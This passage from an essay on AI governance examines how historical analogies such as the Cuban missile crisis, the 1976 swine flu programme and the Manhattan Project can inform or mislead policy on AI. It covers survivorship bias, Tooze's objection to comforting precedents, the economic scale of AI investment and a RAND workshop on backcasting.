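Khong's evidence covers one set of decisions, and historians have paid most attention to wars that went badly. Analogies can also restrain leaders. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba with Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, which made the strike less attractive. Kennedy had also read about the outbreak of war in 1914 and worried about repeating its miscalculations.

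May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt turned this research into practical advice in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They told officials to separate what they knew from what was unclear and what they presumed, then to write down how a past case resembled the present one and how it differed.

One of Neustadt and May's examples was the American swine flu programme of 1976. After a soldier died of a new strain, officials feared another epidemic like that of 1918 and decided to vaccinate the whole population. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. The government stopped the programme after doctors linked the vaccine to a rare form of paralysis. Before the programme began, Russell Alexander, a public health expert, had asked what new evidence would make officials change their plan. Neustadt and May recommended asking this question routinely.

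### Few cases, survivors and missing alternatives

Even a careful official has only a few major technologies to learn from. In all six of the earlier cases, governments failed to keep a technology out of military use once armed forces wanted it. Suppose the cases were independent and chosen at random. The highest rate of exceptions that would still produce six failures in a row at least 5 per cent of the time is given by

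(1 − rate of exceptions)^6 = 0.05

Six failures in six cases are consistent with governments succeeding up to about 39 per cent of the time. The cases are also not independent, since many of the same governments appear in all of them, and the nuclear plans of 1946 drew on earlier plans for aviation.

The historical cases are not a random sample. People remember railways and nuclear energy because of their large effects, and forget most of the inventions that disappointed or that governments stopped. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Those weapons would not appear on a list of technologies that transformed society, so such a list may make control look harder than it is.

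The record is also biased towards disasters that people survived. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) observes that no past technology caused a complete break with existing institutions, and that societies eventually learned to govern even the most disruptive changes. But a destroyed society could not have added its own case to the record. The Nation makes the same point about Kirchwey's warning, noting that nobody would be left to confirm that she was right.

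The hardest problem is that nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. Historians cannot rerun the negotiations of 1946 with a more generous American offer, or the 1990s without controls on encryption. Comparisons within a case can help. The studies of railways and separatism, and of factories near hydroelectric plants, compared many places that received a technology with similar places that did not. They provide better evidence of cause and effect than any comparison between railways and AI, though on much narrower questions.

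### Tooze's objection

In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, the historian Tooze (2026) objects to more than careless comparison. He thinks people facing an uncertain future often look for a past episode whose ending they already know. For example, calling something fascism recalls an enemy that lost, and calling AI a new arms race recalls a contest the superpowers managed. People can find comfort in these endings without mentioning them. He notes that those who invoke the Manhattan Project speak less about Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

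Tooze grants that a hopeful story can rally people, but he thinks it also hides how dangerous and new their situation is. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar complaint about Narayanan and Kapoor, suggesting that their argument is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

Tooze's main example of what is new about AI is the role of money. In his Financial Times column, he describes the Manhattan Project as a model of government-run industrial policy, whereas the leading figures in AI are business people with enormous conflicts of interest. When they warn about catastrophe and ask for regulation, others suspect them of trying to protect their companies from competition. He also cites a colleague, Esteban Actis, who points out that halting the Manhattan Project in 1942 would hardly have affected the American economy, but halting the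 AI boom in 2026 could wreck it.

The difference in scale supports Actis. In *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (2026), the historian Tooze quotes an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that investment in data centres and related equipment will reach $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That averages 3.6 per cent of American national output a year, nine times the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year. Krugman expects that a burst AI bubble would almost certainly cause a recession and slow the recovery from it.

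However, the economic cost does not make stopping impossible. A government could slow the training of new models while letting companies sell the ones they have. That would do less damage than a complete halt, but share prices could still fall sharply because investors have paid partly for future models.

Tooze is right about how officials use the Manhattan Project, but less so about historical comparison in general. People also use nuclear history to frighten, as Garton Ash does with his "AI Hiroshima". Tooze's own argument relies on comparing AI with the Manhattan Project to identify what is new about AI. History is also quite a good guide to the economic danger he describes. Krugman bases his warning on more than a century of burst bubbles, which offer many more cases than the history of nuclear weapons.

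### Questions instead of forecasts

Scholars who defend the use of precedents mostly accept these criticisms and expect less from history. Hatz, for example, values the nuclear comparison as a source of concepts and warnings but doesn't treat it as a template. Using several precedents also makes it harder to rely too much on one attractive story. Makrehchi compares AI with nuclear technology for its extreme risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its effects on work, and with personal computers and the internet for the way it spreads.

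He also proposes five tests of whether AI is still following the pattern of earlier technologies:

- whether simple trends still predict how well models perform;
- whether AI systems substantially improve themselves without human oversight;
- whether audits and incident reports reduce harm;
- whether shortages of computing power, energy and data still limit progress;
- whether schools, labour markets and laws can adapt within years.

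These tests turn a vague argument about history into questions that new evidence can answer, like those Alexander asked about swine flu. But Makrehchi sets no thresholds, so if AI did most of the work in a research project while people still chose the question, supporters and critics of the electricity comparison could both say the result supported them.

Listing differences first, as Neustadt and May's method allows, can also lead to better questions. The Manhattan Project had one customer, public money and no shareholders. An official who notices this before planning an AI version would ask who could stop the work, who would lose money and whether the government should compensate them, even though the history of Los Alamos doesn't contain the answers.

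In June 2024, the research organisation RAND and the Long Run Institute, which promotes the use of business history, held a one-day workshop in Washington to teach officials and executives to use history in this way. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the workshop. The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party.

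The organisers used backcasting, in which participants imagined living in 2045, in a world where AI had helped people to flourish, and then explained how society had got there. In one version of the future they were given, AI supported local production and direct democracy. In the other, people with AI enhancements lived in harmony with people without them. The participants also studied three episodes from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, involving machines that replaced workers, the booms and busts around technologies such as electricity, and the power of monopolies. The organisers intended this history to make the participants' ideas more realistic and, by showing how different the past had been, to help them imagine a very different future.

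Participants raised questions about monopoly in AI, more flexible regulation and cooperation between countries. Lempert and colleagues thought history had widened and grounded the participants' thinking, but they had no comparison group working without it. Most participants already had links to one of the two organisations. The organisers had deliberately left out catastrophes, and none of the three historical episodes was about weapons or arms control. This suited an exercise about hopeful futures, but it meant the lessons depended partly on which cases the organisers had chosen. Lempert and colleagues recommended that future workshops let participants write their own scenarios, invite a wider range of people, and test whether adding history makes any difference.
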